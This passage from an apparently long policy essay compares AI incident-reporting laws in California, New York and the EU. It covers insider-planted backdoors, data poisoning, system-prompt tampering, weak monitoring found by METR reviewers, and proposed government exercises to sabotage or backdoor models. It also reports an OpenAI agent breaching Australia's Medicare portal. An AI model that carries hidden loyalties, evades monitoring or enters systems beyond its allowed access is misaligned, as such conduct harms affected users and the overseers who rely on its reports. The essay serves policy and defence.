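In California, the developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the developer 72 hours to report it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York's deadline can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. Both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

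The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that feared losing many customers might find it cheaper to risk the fine than to disclose, though a proven cover-up would also damage its reputation.

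The states differ most on whistleblowers. California prohibits developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell managers or the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but need not share a report with anyone it accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

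These protections could help against an executive who orders a hidden change, because the engineer who receives the order may be the only witness. But they cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who came across poisoned examples might not qualify, and neither would most of the contractors who rate answers for outside vendors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a legal violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* stresses that this includes breaches of the act's transparency rules, because those rules are binding. New York's act has no whistleblower protections. Legislators dropped them during negotiations, along with a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

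### A million stolen chats and a backdoor that has not fired

Suppose a large AI company with users in Europe and the United States discovers that one employee has copied a million chats and another has planted a backdoor in its main model. Nobody has used the backdoor's trigger yet. The table shows which rules would require a report.

| Rules | A million copied chats | A backdoor that has not fired |
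|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, to a data protection authority within 72 hours, and to the affected users if the risk to them is high | No, unless it has already affected personal data |
| AI Act and code of practice | No, unless the company's model was involved | Possibly, in an updated report to the AI Office with no fixed deadline |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |

The company would have until Thursday morning to notify a European authority of the stolen chats. If the chats were readable and described people's illnesses or affairs, it would almost certainly have to tell the European users too. Neither state AI law would apply, because both concern dangerous models and don't cover the theft of conversations. Every American state has a general data breach law, but these laws mostly cover listed details such as identity numbers, bank accounts and passwords, which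 a chat about a user's affair might not contain.

Even the GDPR's deadline only limits how long a company may stay silent after it discovers a theft, so it does little about thefts that nobody has noticed. At Coinbase, bribed support agents copied customers' details for more than four months before the company uncovered the scheme. A legal deadline does not make companies look harder for such thefts, and it might even discourage them from looking.

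The backdoor shows a larger gap. The first part of the American definition covers unauthorized changes to a model's weights only if they result in death or injury, which has not happened yet. The fourth part covers deception by a model, but a dormant backdoor has not deceived anyone. The company could remove the backdoor, dismiss the employee and tell no authority. Other companies would not learn how the employee got past the checks, and the employee might apply to one of them for a job.

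The European code comes closest to covering this case because it recognises near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company that signs the code must update its safety report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that events, such as near misses, have materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but if a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* notes that the Commission has issued a standard form for reporting serious incidents.

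The American definition has another gap because it mentions only weights. If a backdoor led to bad medical advice that injured one patient, the company would have to report it. But the first part of the definition would not apply if an employee caused the same injury by editing the system prompt, because the weights would be unchanged. Editing the prompt is also the easier attack, as the changes to Grok showed.

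Legislators could close both gaps by requiring a confidential report of any deliberate, unauthorised change to a released model, its training data or its instructions, whether or not it has caused harm. Limiting reports to deliberate changes would exclude most of the honest mistakes that could otherwise overwhelm a small office, though companies might be tempted to classify sabotage as a mistake. California's law provides for an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what counts as an incident. New York's new office will be able to recommend changes to any part of the state's act in yearly reports from 2028.

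The public will learn little from the reports companies file. Both states exempt them from public-records requests. California may share them with legislators and the governor, but officials may first redact what companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymous totals. A detailed account of a backdoor could help someone copy it, and companies may be more candid in private, but secrecy also means users will not learn whether someone tampered with their own chatbot.

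### What happened when outsiders needed to know

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

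The delay was at least two months, many times the 72 hours that New York will allow. But the deadlines in these laws start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. If OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than a stricter deadline would. If it did know, a deadline would have helped if it covered this kind of incident, but a breach with minor effects would probably not have met either state's definition of a critical safety incident.

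The reports would also have gone to the wrong place, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code mainly require developers to inform their own regulators, not the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. An AI agent that is an insider at the company running it can be an intruder in another organisation's systems. The owner of those systems urgently needs to know what the agent read or changed, and would not learn this from a confidential report to an office in California.

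Regulators can also demand information. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The agency is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

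Such demands could uncover events that no reporting law covers, including a backdoor that was never triggered. They can also reach executives, whom internal investigators may be unable to question. A company that promised users that no one acting alone could edit its chatbot's instructions might have to produce records showing whether this was true. But investigators have to know roughly what to ask for, and they usually arrive long after the event. The subpoenas are not evidence that either company broke the law, but Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

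### What METR's reviewers could see

Independent reviewers can look for problems before anything goes wrong. In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its models is low. This kind of misalignment would include a secret loyalty planted by an insider. The public version covers the claim in less than a page, in a chapter of more than 60 pages.

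Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They saw Anthropic's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

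Of Jurkovic and colleagues' findings, the one on monitoring is the most relevant to insider threats. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would therefore have been too reassured.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they could not test the monitoring or check the company's account against its systems. They would have had little chance of noticing if somebody at Anthropic had left an embarrassing incident out of the internal version. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

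The employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October for six METR staff goes much further. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, with company computers and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses. The company can still redact confidential information.

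The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also did a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

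Wider access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but left the public less able to check them. METR partly made up for this by listing the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than trusting only the company, because METR does not sell the product. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite reviewers. Neither state law requires outside reviews, although both require large developers to describe how they use them.

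The European code goes further and calls for independent evaluators to test most new models with systemic risk, unless the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Under the code, companies also should not retaliate against outside researchers who follow certain rules when testing released models, and normally should not delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. Such tests would help detect dangerous abilities much more than hidden loyalties, which auditors seldom find by questioning a model. To investigate insiders, reviewers would also need access logs, training records and the freedom to interview staff without a manager present.

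### Government exercises, standards and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies cannot deal with foreign intelligence services and insider threats alone. They want the US government to run exercises that test the companies' defences. They base the idea on a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, showed that American military networks and critical infrastructure were poorly protected.

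In one part of the exercises, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach training data and computers. In the other, private security firms would try to sabotage or backdoor a model. This division makes sense because few people are expert in both break-ins and machine learning. The security firms would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round until the defenders could stop them. This would show how much protection a company needs.

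One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for AI developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose that NIST, the US standards institute, write voluntary security standards that cover tampering as well as theft. The standards would have three levels, roughly matching RAND's upper three. The lowest would protect against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that can spend up to $1 billion and deploy 1,000 people over several years. The standards would include a way to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using. Outsiders could then check, for example, whether Grok runs on the prompts xAI publishes.

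A third proposal is a centre where AI developers, cloud companies and security agencies would exchange warnings. Agencies could tell companies about a foreign recruitment campaign, and companies could share details of new poisoning methods. The centre could also help companies notice when the same people are trying to bribe staff at several of them. Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for these exchanges, because competitors that share such information may fear breaking competition law. The proposed members are five large developers, four cloud companies and four government agencies. The list excludes the smaller inference providers and routers that leaked prompts in 2026, which may need the help more.

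The most straightforward objection is that strong security may be expensive to operate. An exercise that damaged a real training run could also waste millions of dollars, so Banerjee and Aarne would use isolated copies of the training systems, though they are not sure the copies would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test poisoning in pre-training, where an attack has to survive all the later stages.

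Banerjee and Aarne would classify the test results to keep attackers from using them, and share only anonymized lessons among the companies. But users would then not know which chatbot had failed, and a company would face no public pressure to improve. The government could instead give each company time to make repairs, then publish whether it passed while keeping the methods secret.

The exercises would also give intelligence agencies detailed knowledge of how to enter AI companies and alter their models unnoticed. These agencies have their own reasons to want access to private conversations or influence over what a chatbot says about a war or an election. Users outside the United States would have particular reason to worry, since they can't vote there and have little legal protection from American intelligence gathering. Companies that depend on federal contracts might find it hard to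 refuse an informal request. If a government ordered a hidden change, the executives who carried it out could call it authorised, and staff who objected might be legally barred from discussing it.

Supporters of giving government agencies access to these companies can argue that hostile states will probe the companies anyway, and that no private firm has as much experience of stopping them as the agencies do. This is a good argument for government help with defence, but the agencies' access should be temporary and every action they take should be logged. The log should go to reviewers who work for neither the company nor the agencies, and who are allowed to report unexplained changes to a court or legislature.
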